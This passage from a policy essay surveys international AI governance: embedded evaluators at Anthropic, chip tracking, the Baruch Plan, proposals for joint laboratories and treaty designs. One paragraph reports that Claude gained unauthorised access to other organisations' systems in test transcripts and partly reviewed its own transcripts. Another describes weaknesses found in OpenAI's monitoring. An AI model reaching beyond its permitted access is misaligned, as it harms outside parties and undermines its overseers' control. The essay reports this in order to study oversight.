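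The redactions make it more important that METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. People who read only the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

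Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science is not yet mature enough to justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Financial auditors check accounts against agreed standards, but AI companies make few standardised claims about loss of control, and nobody has a settled method for testing them. If evaluators have to rely on private judgement, other researchers can't help improve the methods. Her argument is a good reason to publish more of the evidence, though outside reviewers can already catch a miscounted survey or a misleading summary.

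### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators stay at the company instead of visiting once. The closest existing model is bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US regulator, stations examiners at the largest national banks, where they can demand records and question staff year-round. The banks fund this through fees to the agency, but the agency hires the examiners and decides where they work.

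Anthropic began giving six METR employees similar access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have workspace and company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, though Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

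| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Bank records and staff, by law | Like an employee's, by agreement | Like an employee's, by agreement |
| Who pays | Banks, through fees to the agency | Donors; Anthropic supplies equipment | Anthropic, directly |
| Right to publish | Very little; findings are confidential | Conclusions, with some redactions | No common standard yet |
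| Power to order changes | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. This access would help them check compliance with a rule like the 60-day wait, which a few engineers might break by quietly using the wrong model.

Preparing for outside review can also lead a company to find problems itself. After scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic's staff noticed that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the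 company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged in this wider search, so Anthropic was partly using the model to check itself.

OpenAI has allowed shorter visits. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks was enough to expose a large gap in monitoring, but visitors can't detect gaps that appear after they leave.

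### Who pays, and who gets captured

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should own no shares in a developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits these criteria poorly, because a harsh report could endanger both its contract and its supplier.

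METR has less reason to worry about money because it relies on donations, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But it still needs companies to give it access, and an evaluator can be reluctant to lose that even if it doesn't take their money. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the need for good relations had affected the design of a pilot review. Companies had a "silent exit option", which suggests that one could withdraw without the public hearing about it.

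Government examiners can also become too deferential to the companies they supervise. Carmen Segarra, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman Sachs, and lost her job in 2012. Regulators can reduce this risk by rotating staff and restricting which jobs they can take after they leave. Regulators also have to act on what their examiners find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors.

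An evaluator with no legal powers depends even more on publicity. A sensible law would fund evaluators through a levy on all frontier developers, have an agency assign them to developers, and require each developer to respond publicly to their findings. It should also guarantee evaluators access, since a company can now end the arrangement when the findings become inconvenient.

### Following the chips

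Evaluators inside the known companies won't notice a secret project elsewhere. Tracking AI chips offers a way to look for one, because NVIDIA designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. A registry could begin with their sales records and list each chip's owner and location, and owners would have to report each resale.

Training Heron would occupy 16,000 chips for about 90 days, at the speed assumed earlier. With cooling, the chips would draw very roughly 20 megawatts, as much as 16,000 American homes. The power company would notice, and satellites can often spot a large data centre's cooling equipment. But neither the power use nor the cooling equipment would show whether the chips were training Heron or running an older model for customers.

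Several methods could fill in the picture, but most of the tools that would show what a chip is doing remain proposals.

| Method | What it could show | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and export records | Who first bought the chips | In use, but resale can break the trail |
| Cloud billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | In use inside companies |
| Site inspections | Whether chips are where the owner says | In use for some exports |
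| Signed messages from a chip | That the chip is genuine and runs approved low-level software | Available on some recent chips |
| Signal-delay tests | That a chip is within a certain distance | NVIDIA built optional software in 2025 |
| Usage meters | How much computing a chip has done | Proposed |
| Stored training snapshots | Whether a run matches its declared purpose | Proposed |

Signal-delay tests can limit where a chip might be, because data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in China. Its owner could delay the answer but couldn't make it arrive faster than light allows. The test fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and uses it in another machine, so the hardware has to resist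 tampering.

A usage meter would count operations and might stop the chip until an authority renewed its permit. Snapshots of the model's weights would reveal more than a count of operations. In a scheme that researcher Yonadav Shavit published in 2023, chips occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the weights during training, and the developer keeps a record of the data and code. Inspectors then pick some chips, repeat short stretches of the training and check whether the results match the fingerprints. They could do this on the developer's premises, without taking the model away.

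Inspectors could detect a forbidden run by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and the run uses 10,000 of them, or 1%. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one from the run is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For the same chance of detecting a run on 1,000 chips, they would have to check about 3,000. This assumes that every chip is registered and that its stored record is accurate.

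Smuggling violates the first assumption. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's advanced chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under two months if they were all in one place. Chips made outside the system would be even harder to count, and China is building its own chips.

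Cloud companies could help by identifying customers who rent thousands of chips. The Biden administration proposed requiring this for foreign customers in January 2024 but left office without finalizing the rule. Billing records would also help catch a developer that split one training run among several cloud companies, if someone could compare the companies' records.

### Trade secrets

Companies have reason to fear leaks. A training method worth months of progress may fit on one page, and an evaluator who works for several rivals could accidentally reveal one company's method to another. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

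Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models, and had later probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes no sensitive information leaked, but called both incidents near misses.

These risks justify keeping the most sensitive records on the company's premises and limiting what evaluators publish, but they are a much weaker reason to deny evaluators access. Anthropic's redactions may have protected useful secrets, but an official with the right clearance could still read the full evidence. The company shouldn't have the final say on what counts as secret, since embarrassing facts and commercially valuable ones often appear in the same document.

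### State surveillance

A government that records every computation could learn what journalists, political opponents and foreign companies are doing. The power to switch off chips remotely would be even more dangerous. The sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that officials may use a broad power quickly and explain it later. Buyers abroad have the same worry. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and the company denied that there were any.

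A narrower system would measure total use in large clusters and exclude personal computers. It would store digital fingerprints of the data rather than the data itself, and officials would need a court order to look further. It would miss some violations that broader surveillance would catch, but that seems acceptable, at least for rules aimed at training runs that need thousands of chips.

### Small and efficient runs

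The objection about small runs is harder to answer. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10,000 chips about 29 days. If efficiency doubles every year, as in the earlier example, then after three years 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in 36 days. Inspectors would need a sample about ten times as large to catch that run, and a cluster of that size is easier to hide in an ordinary data centre.

Compute tracking is best at finding large new projects before training becomes efficient enough for them to stay below the compute threshold. Evaluators inside the leading companies could warn officials when a new method makes the current threshold obsolete, which officials could not learn from chip records alone.

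Even a good register would miss people who start with somebody else's model. They can take published weights and briefly train them for hacking or biology, using a small fraction of the computing power that the original developer needed.

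## Building and sharing safe systems jointly

Some proposals would make inspection easier by allowing only one organisation, shared by many countries, to train the most powerful AI models. Any other large training run that inspectors found would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. Milder proposals would have a shared body do research, or buy AI for poorer countries, while companies kept competing. The idea of joint control goes back to 1946, when the United States proposed it for atomic energy.

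### The Baruch Plan

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, was the main author of the original version of the Baruch Plan, which the State Department received in March 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that it was based on the belief that inspection alone could not be trusted. Under this version, a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant, while countries could operate power stations under licence. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a decisive lead by seizing the nearest one if the system broke down.

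Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a tougher version in a speech that June. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces it. Countries that accepted control would get research reactors, radioactive tracers and some nuclear power. Only the authority could research atomic explosives, so that it would know more than anyone who might try to cheat. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge. Baruch also demanded that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment.

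Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months. Its plan also kept the veto. In the final vote that December, ten countries supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

The veto clause attracted the most criticism at the time. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called it "unrealistic". The clause probably mattered less than either side thought, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. The order of the steps was a bigger obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States still had its bombs and could walk away. Moscow would also have seen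 any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington as a threat.

Neither the American nor the Soviet government was trying very hard to agree by then. Zaidi and Dafoe find that American officials had given up hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for its propaganda value. Many of them expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Better diplomacy alone would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan.

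A weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, followed in 1957. It inspects nuclear sites but doesn't own the world's nuclear materials. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, adds that prospectors had by then found far more uranium than anyone expected, so owning all the mines was no longer realistic. Advanced chips are currently easier to control than uranium turned out to be, but China is working to make its own. AI also differs from atomic energy in 1946 because private companies already sell it worldwide. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. That fits what happened with atomic energy, though one case can't prove it.

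### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose such a monopoly for AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Only the consortium's single laboratory could train models above a computing limit, and they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's later plan has the same limit but would forbid all larger runs. MAGIC's member states would make cloud companies block larger runs outside the consortium and would check on one another. They would also deny chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

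The laboratory would begin by trying to match roughly GPT-4's capabilities with designs it could prove safe. It would move on to stronger models only after succeeding, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Nobody can prove a frontier model safe today, so the wait could be long. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer designs may perform worse, and they want a monopoly partly because such designs would lose in an open market.

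The weights would stay at one heavily guarded site without an internet connection, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Researchers would see only their own part of the work and could go to prison for leaking it. The consortium would first release results from narrow scientific systems, such as new medicines, after checking them for danger. If it later built safe general-purpose systems, member states could use them and share the profits.

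The proposal has no voting rule, which is a serious gap. If every member had a veto, the laboratory could be very cautious or very reckless, depending on which decision required a vote. One worried government could block a new training run if each run needed the members' approval, but if training continued until the members voted to stop it, one ambitious government could keep it going.

Hausenloy and colleagues also leave aside whether governments would agree. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first ban large training runs at home, then turn their bans into a treaty. Miotti later founded the campaign group ControlAI, whose *Cold War to Code War* concludes from Baruch's failure that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit.

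### Buying AI for countries that lack it

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would buy access to AI systems from leading developers or pay for new ones, adapt the systems to local needs, and set fair prices. It would not stop anyone else from building AI. Its model is Gavi, a partnership that pools donors' money and negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poorer countries.

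Suppose Malawi's health ministry wanted Heron to advise rural clinics in Chichewa. The Collaborative could negotiate a price and pay for testing in that language. The developer could keep the weights private and its virology filters in place. But the clinics would still need electricity, internet connections and trained staff. Ho and colleagues concede that such obstacles are much more fundamental than a lack of access to AI, and they doubt that the Collaborative would do more for poor countries than other kinds of aid.

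They don't propose a voting rule either. On Gavi's board, donor governments and recipient governments each have five of the 28 seats, and vaccine manufacturers have two. A similar board would give AI companies a small say in an organisation that buys from them.

Ho and colleagues also suggest a more ambitious role for the Collaborative. As a neutral coalition with powerful models of its own, it could repair critical software and give experts a head start on new threats. Countries might then worry less about falling behind in an AI race. However, a model strong enough for this work would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the Collaborative would have to restrict the movement of its weights. It could also safely admit fewer countries as it became more useful for security, and might have to exclude those with military aims or admit only those that accept safety rules.

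### A CERN for AI

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to do research that none could afford alone. Each member state has one vote on its council. People who call for a "CERN for AI" want quite different things.

Ho and colleagues' version, the AI Safety Project, would study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse. It would have plenty of computing power but would borrow models from companies. It would publish its safety findings, while member states could own or cheaply license its other inventions. Companies might refuse to lend their models, since a visiting researcher could copy the weights. Ho and colleagues reply that many tests can be run while the model stays on the company's servers, and that research on a model's internal workings could often use an older model. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the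 companies where they are most useful, though joint appointments would help.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from early 2025, describes something much larger. It would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years and would eventually be able to build some of the world's most advanced models. Research teams across Europe would do the less sensitive work, and the institution's own staff would do the rest at a secure site. As its models became more dangerous, the institution would go from publishing their weights to licensing them to qualified firms, and finally to keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access to the models. Licensing is the weakest of these arrangements, because the weights could be stolen from any firm that has a copy.

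| | MAGIC | Frontier AI Collaborative | European CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country that signs; probably led by the US and China | Governments, companies and charities | EU and EEA countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada |
| Who decides | No voting rule | No voting rule | A board of national representatives sets strategy; companies advise |
| Where the weights are | One isolated site | With developers or under tight controls | Public, licensed or on its own servers, depending on the danger |
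| Who may use the results | Member states, after safety checks | Mainly underserved countries | Anyone for open models; licensed firms and customers for others |
| What outsiders get | Lower risk, but no chips | Protection from shared threats | Open models and the chance to join later |
| State in December 2026 | Not built | Not built | Small EU programmes, but no central laboratory |

The European Commission has invoked CERN as a model for AI research but has adopted little of the blueprint's plan. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* quotes the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promising a research council that would pool Europe's resources as CERN does. In November 2025 the Commission launched RAISE, a "virtual institute" for AI in science with a €107 million pilot (ERA Portal Austria, 2025), about a three-hundredth of the funding the blueprint proposes. CADE's *EU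 launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* describes RAISE as a distributed network.

The European Commission's most direct attempt to build a frontier model is a competition, described in its *Turning strategy into action* (2026). The competition offered one team up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year to train an open model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters. If that share came to 1,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier, the team would have about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is roughly a third of what the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needed, but plenty for a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters. The Commission encourages mixture-of-experts designs.

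Constantin (2026) reports in *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* that CERN itself signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral in October. The two plan to train a model on billions of simulated particle collisions, but did not disclose a budget. The model would be a tool for physicists, so it would not substitute for a joint AI laboratory.

Hoos and Irgens argue in *The European Commission is playing with words* that none of the Commission's schemes resembles CERN, which has a treaty, stable public funding, a single site and independence from any one government or institution. They lead CAIRNE, a network of AI researchers that wants such a laboratory, but their description is accurate. The Centre for Future Generations complained in *The RAISE trilemma* that the Commission was trying to do too much at once.

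*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs through a public-private partnership, on the grounds that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving them to companies or one state. The partnership would exclude China, so it is closer to pursuing strategic advantage than to Baruch's plan, and China would have good reason to see it as a rival.

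### Paying countries to accept limits

A country that gives up the chance to build its own frontier AI will want something in return. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, makes this exchange the centre of a proposed agreement. O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, asks members for three linked commitments:

- regulate frontier developers at home to common safety standards
- share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out
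- keep chips and dangerous models away from countries that would undercut the agreement

An international body would set standards and conduct inspections, and each government would apply the standards to its own companies. There would be no joint laboratory. Sharing benefits compensates members for the burden of the rules, and a country that broke the standards could lose its access to advanced chips and models. Chip controls make the agreement enforceable because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

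The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share nuclear technology with countries that promised not to make weapons. Some recipients made them anyway. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. O'Keefe warns that a country could likewise leave the agreement and keep the shared chips and weights.

The timing of the benefits therefore matters as well as their size. Suppose a country expects benefits worth 100 over ten years and could gain 40 by breaking the rules, but would then lose all future benefits. If the benefits arrive as access worth 10 a year, it still has 90 to lose after the first year, so it complies. If it gets chips worth 60 on the first day and access worth 4 a year, it has only 36 to lose after a year, so it does better by breaking the rules and keeping the chips. Even the first arrangement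 stops working after six years, when only 40 remains, unless the members renew it.

### Access, computing power, revenue and weights

| What members share | What the recipient gains | What the provider gives away | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Answers, within the provider's filters | Little, although bulk answers can help train a copy | The provider closes the accounts |
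| Hosted computing power | The means to run or train its own models | Some control over what runs there | The provider switches it off |
| Chips | The same, on its own territory | The hardware and most control over it | The recipient keeps them |
| Revenue | Money for any purpose | Money, but no AI directly | Future payments stop |
| Weights | The whole model, including abilities that safeguards blocked | Permanent control of the model | The recipient keeps its copies |

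Members don't have to treat chips, software and applications alike. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out that someone can support controls on chips but oppose them on software. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advises the US government to help other countries get useful AI applications, partly so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing.

Hosted access is the safest benefit for a provider to offer, but it is also the one that recipients can least rely on keeping. Foreign customers lost Fable 5 within hours when the US government restricted it, and governments that remember this will ask for chips or weights instead. A treaty could reduce this risk by guaranteeing service unless an independent panel found a breach. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to take the lead in saying what would attract them, and notes that some of them think the nuclear agency's benefit programmes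 delivered less than promised.

Sharing profits is simpler but would not yet persuade many governments. If a joint project made $10 billion in profit a year and shared a tenth of it among countries with two billion people, they would receive 50 cents per person. Shared profits could become a strong incentive only if AI became far more profitable and the agreement fixed each country's share in advance.

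Some pieces of Chips for Peace already exist separately. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and the EU and several American states regulate frontier developers. Companies decide who may use their most powerful models, sometimes under government pressure. But no agreement gives countries a right to benefits in return for accepting limits. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) observes that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours in January 2026. This is some evidence that AI can bring unfriendly states into the same framework, though joining is a much smaller concession than giving up a frontier programme.

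### Would one project be safer than several?

A single laboratory with the only superhuman AI would have enormous power, and so would anyone who captured it. Supporters point out that a handful of companies already have much of this power, and that most countries have no say in how they use it. But those companies limit one another, and a monopoly would have no rival to limit it. Shared ownership is a safeguard only if the members can stop the laboratory's leaders and the host country can't seize the site. Oppenheimer's group proposed spreading nuclear plants across countries to guard against seizure. This would work less well for AI, because one stolen copy of the weights is as good as the original.

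Theft is a problem for rival companies too. Suppose six companies have comparable models, and spies have a 5% chance each year of stealing each one. The chance of at least one theft a year is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A single laboratory would be safer unless concentrating on it raised the spies' annual chance of success above 26%. But a theft from it would do more damage, because the thieves would have a model that no law-abiding country could match outside the laboratory. The Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, failed to keep its secrets from Soviet spies at Los Alamos, who helped Stalin build his bomb. It is therefore a poor example for Hausenloy and colleagues to cite as evidence that large projects can keep secrets.

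Competition also exposes mistakes. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Anthropic's model, and independent testers routinely check companies' claims about released models. An isolated laboratory would lose much of this scrutiny. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that MAGIC could consist of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with independent scientific leadership. That would restore some disagreement but create more sites to guard. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that developers discover some of a model's abilities only after a million people have used it. They use this to argue against today's methods, but a laboratory that releases very little could also miss such abilities.

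Competition encourages companies to skip safety checks. A joint laboratory with a monopoly could take the time to complete them, but whether it would depends on its member governments. After paying tens of billions for the laboratory, they would want results, and some would want military ones.

A joint project could also speed up the technology it was meant to contain. It would bring together talented people and a lot of computing power, and its discoveries could leak. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that gets the same ability from a smaller model. The method might make the laboratory's own systems easier to control, but anyone who applied it to the largest existing models could make them much more powerful.

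The risk is greatest when a new laboratory does nothing to restrain existing ones. A European CERN for AI would add another developer at or near the frontier, and the blueprint's stated aims include making Europe more competitive. Its research on reliability might still be worth the extra competition, especially if American and Chinese companies adopted it. MAGIC would avoid adding a competitor by closing the others' frontier programmes, but this would require the kind of agreement between great powers that Baruch could not get. An institute that only did safety research on borrowed models would add least to the race and could start without such an agreement, if companies were willing to lend their models.

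## Agreements between states

Governments can leave AI development to their own companies and agree on the rules those companies must follow. This requires less of governments than a shared laboratory does, but each one still has to believe that the others will enforce the rules at home.

### Why national rules leave gaps

If Britain alone required a licence to train a model like Heron, the company could rent a data centre in a country without such a rule and train Heron there. Britain could forbid sales to British customers, but the model would still exist. If someone in a third country used it to make a virus, the virus could still reach Britain. Britain would have lost a developer without making anyone much safer, and other governments that saw this might be less willing to adopt a similar rule.

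*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and finds that they give similar reasons for acting internationally: harm crosses borders, competition pushes states to neglect safety, and the global supply chain for AI hardware makes it hard for one country to check compliance alone.

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models, so strict laws in those two countries would cover most frontier development for now, even with gaps elsewhere. The harder problem is that each country fears that restraining its own companies would let the other get ahead.

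### A treaty with audits and a power to pause

After their review, Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would work in four steps:

1. Member states agree on a threshold of training compute.
2. A developer that crosses it undergoes audits of its model, its information security and the way it governs itself.
3. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, oversees the audits.
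4. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, they can pause development.

The treaty allows development to continue unless the institutes find such a risk, so it is milder than MIRI's halt. It is stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which allows officials to act only when a catastrophe is imminent.

Choosing the threshold would be difficult. In the proposals reviewed, regulation starts at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. At the chip speed assumed earlier, one chip could complete the smaller run in about a month, while the larger run would take 10,000 chips the same time. Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding 10,000 chips but almost no chance of finding one. Members would also have to keep revising the threshold. Under one proposal, they would meet in Geneva at least once a year, while other researchers suggest a review as often as every couple of months.

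Auditors would then need evidence strong enough to justify stopping another country's leading company. Britain's institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model can pass a test of biological knowledge without being able to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would persuade a sceptical government, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts get further with the model than without it. Such a trial would be slow and would have to avoid teaching anyone to make a weapon.

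Members would also need a voting rule. Suppose ten institutes each have a 70% chance of recognising an unacceptable risk and a 5% chance of wrongly seeing one in a harmless project. If any single institute could order a pause, false alarms would stop about 40% of harmless projects. If all ten had to agree, they would stop only 3% of dangerous ones. If at least three had to agree, they would stop more than 99% of dangerous projects and about 1% of harmless ones. The calculation assumes that the institutes judge independently, which they wouldn't if they all relied on the same tests or took instructions from their governments.

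A treaty binds only the states that join it. Scholefield and colleagues therefore include incentives, along with auditing and verification, among the processes an agreement needs. A state that stayed out could train any AI system it liked unless members withheld something it wanted, such as chips.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues made that pressure central to their 2023 proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The proposal calls for an international organisation to write minimum standards for civilian AI. Each country would put the standards into its own law and supervise its own developers. The organisation would audit each country's regulators rather than its companies, and certify the whole jurisdiction if the regulators were doing their job properly.

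Members would refuse to import goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. Aviation already works partly like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses how well other countries supervise their airlines, and if a country falls short, its airlines can't add new flights to the United States.

This design keeps most company secrets with a national regulator, which many governments would find easier to accept than foreign auditors. But it also lets a government that wants lax rules appoint a regulator who only looks competent on paper. And because the design excludes military AI, a state could move a forbidden project into its defence ministry.

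The trade penalty works only if certified countries buy enough of an uncertified country's exports. Suppose a country would gain 10 a year by using lax rules to attract developers, and earns 30 a year from exporting AI-based goods and services. If certified countries buy a fifth of those exports, it loses 6 by staying out but gains 10, so it stays out. If they buy more than a third, it does better to join. A group of small countries would therefore have little influence, but the EU and the United States together would have a lot. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether AI had helped design a product such as a chair, so certified countries would probably restrict AI services and chips.

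### National standards and non-proliferation

In *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager classify ways of governing a powerful technology by who enforces the rules. Companies and professions can police themselves, national governments can enforce standards, or states can set up an international regime. The researchers think self-policing fails when the reward for a harmful act outweighs the disapproval it brings. National standards are promising for regulating how people use AI, but countries can undermine them by lowering them to compete with each other.

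For technologies with military uses, they find only one kind of multilateral regime with a strong historical precedent, which they call "non-proliferation+". It limits who may have the technology and sets norms for how its holders may use it. The model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states kept their bombs and the other members gave up the right to build any in return for help with nuclear power.

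The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty held up better than many people expected, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built bombs, and North Korea built its own after announcing its withdrawal. A similar treaty for AI would limit the number of states that could misuse a frontier model. It would do much less to prevent loss of control, because that danger is greatest in the countries that would be allowed to continue developing these models. It would also work only if nobody published the models' weights.

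| Design | What members do | What happens to a state that stays out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Accept audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | No audits; members would have to add incentives or penalties | Tests may not justify a pause |
| Jurisdictional certification | Regulate at home and let outsiders check the regulators | Loses export markets and possibly chips | Needs large markets; omits military AI |
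| Non-proliferation+ | Limit who has the technology and how they use it | Members try to deny it the technology | Restrains the leaders least |

### Lessons from five security agreements

The most useful historical comparison is *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which examines the powers, decision-making and failures of five sets of agreements on dangerous technologies.

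| Agreement | How members check one another | A notable failure |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspections of nuclear sites | Iran's secret programme, exposed in 2002 |
| START treaties on American and Russian arsenals | Inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | Russia stopped inspections in 2022 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine inspections and investigations of alleged breaches | Syria used chemical weapons |
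| Biological Weapons Convention | Consultation and voluntary reports | The Soviet Union's secret programme |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use technology | Shared control lists and discussion | Russia blocked updates to the lists |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that any AI agreement will probably need inspections, since the largest breach went undetected under the agreement that relies on self-reporting. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's programme, and defectors revealed the Soviet one. Insiders could also reveal breaches of an AI agreement, because engineers change jobs often and a large training run involves many of them. A treaty could require each member to protect people who report breaches to the international body.

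Other features of nuclear and chemical agreements would transfer to AI too. The IAEA reserves 13 of its board's 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and an AI agency could likewise guarantee seats to the United States and China while other countries elected the rest. Both the nuclear and chemical inspectorates reward members by helping them use the technology peacefully. Under the first START treaty, each side permanently stationed inspectors at some of the other's sites, much as embedded evaluators now work inside Anthropic.

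Counting works less well for AI than for missiles. A missile is a large object that its owner cannot copy quickly, so a limit on missiles stays meaningful for decades. Inspectors could count data centres and chips in a similar way, but a model's weights fit on a few disks, and chips that serve customers one day can train a forbidden model the next.

Arms treaties also change slowly. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first added to its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals in 2019, 22 years after it took effect. An AI threshold would be out of date within a year or two. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so one hostile member can block every revision. To avoid these problems, an AI treaty could let a technical committee adjust the threshold within fixed limits, with members voting only on larger changes.

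Punishing a great power would be harder still. The IAEA can't impose penalties itself, so it reports breaches to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, as it did on Iran. China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for AI, can each veto such a decision. An AI agency with the same powers could therefore act against almost any country except these two.

Russia stopped inspections under New START for reasons that had little to do with the treaty, which was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be extended again. President Putin blamed Western support for Ukraine. A dispute over Taiwan could similarly end an American-Chinese AI agreement, even if both sides were complying with it.

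### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

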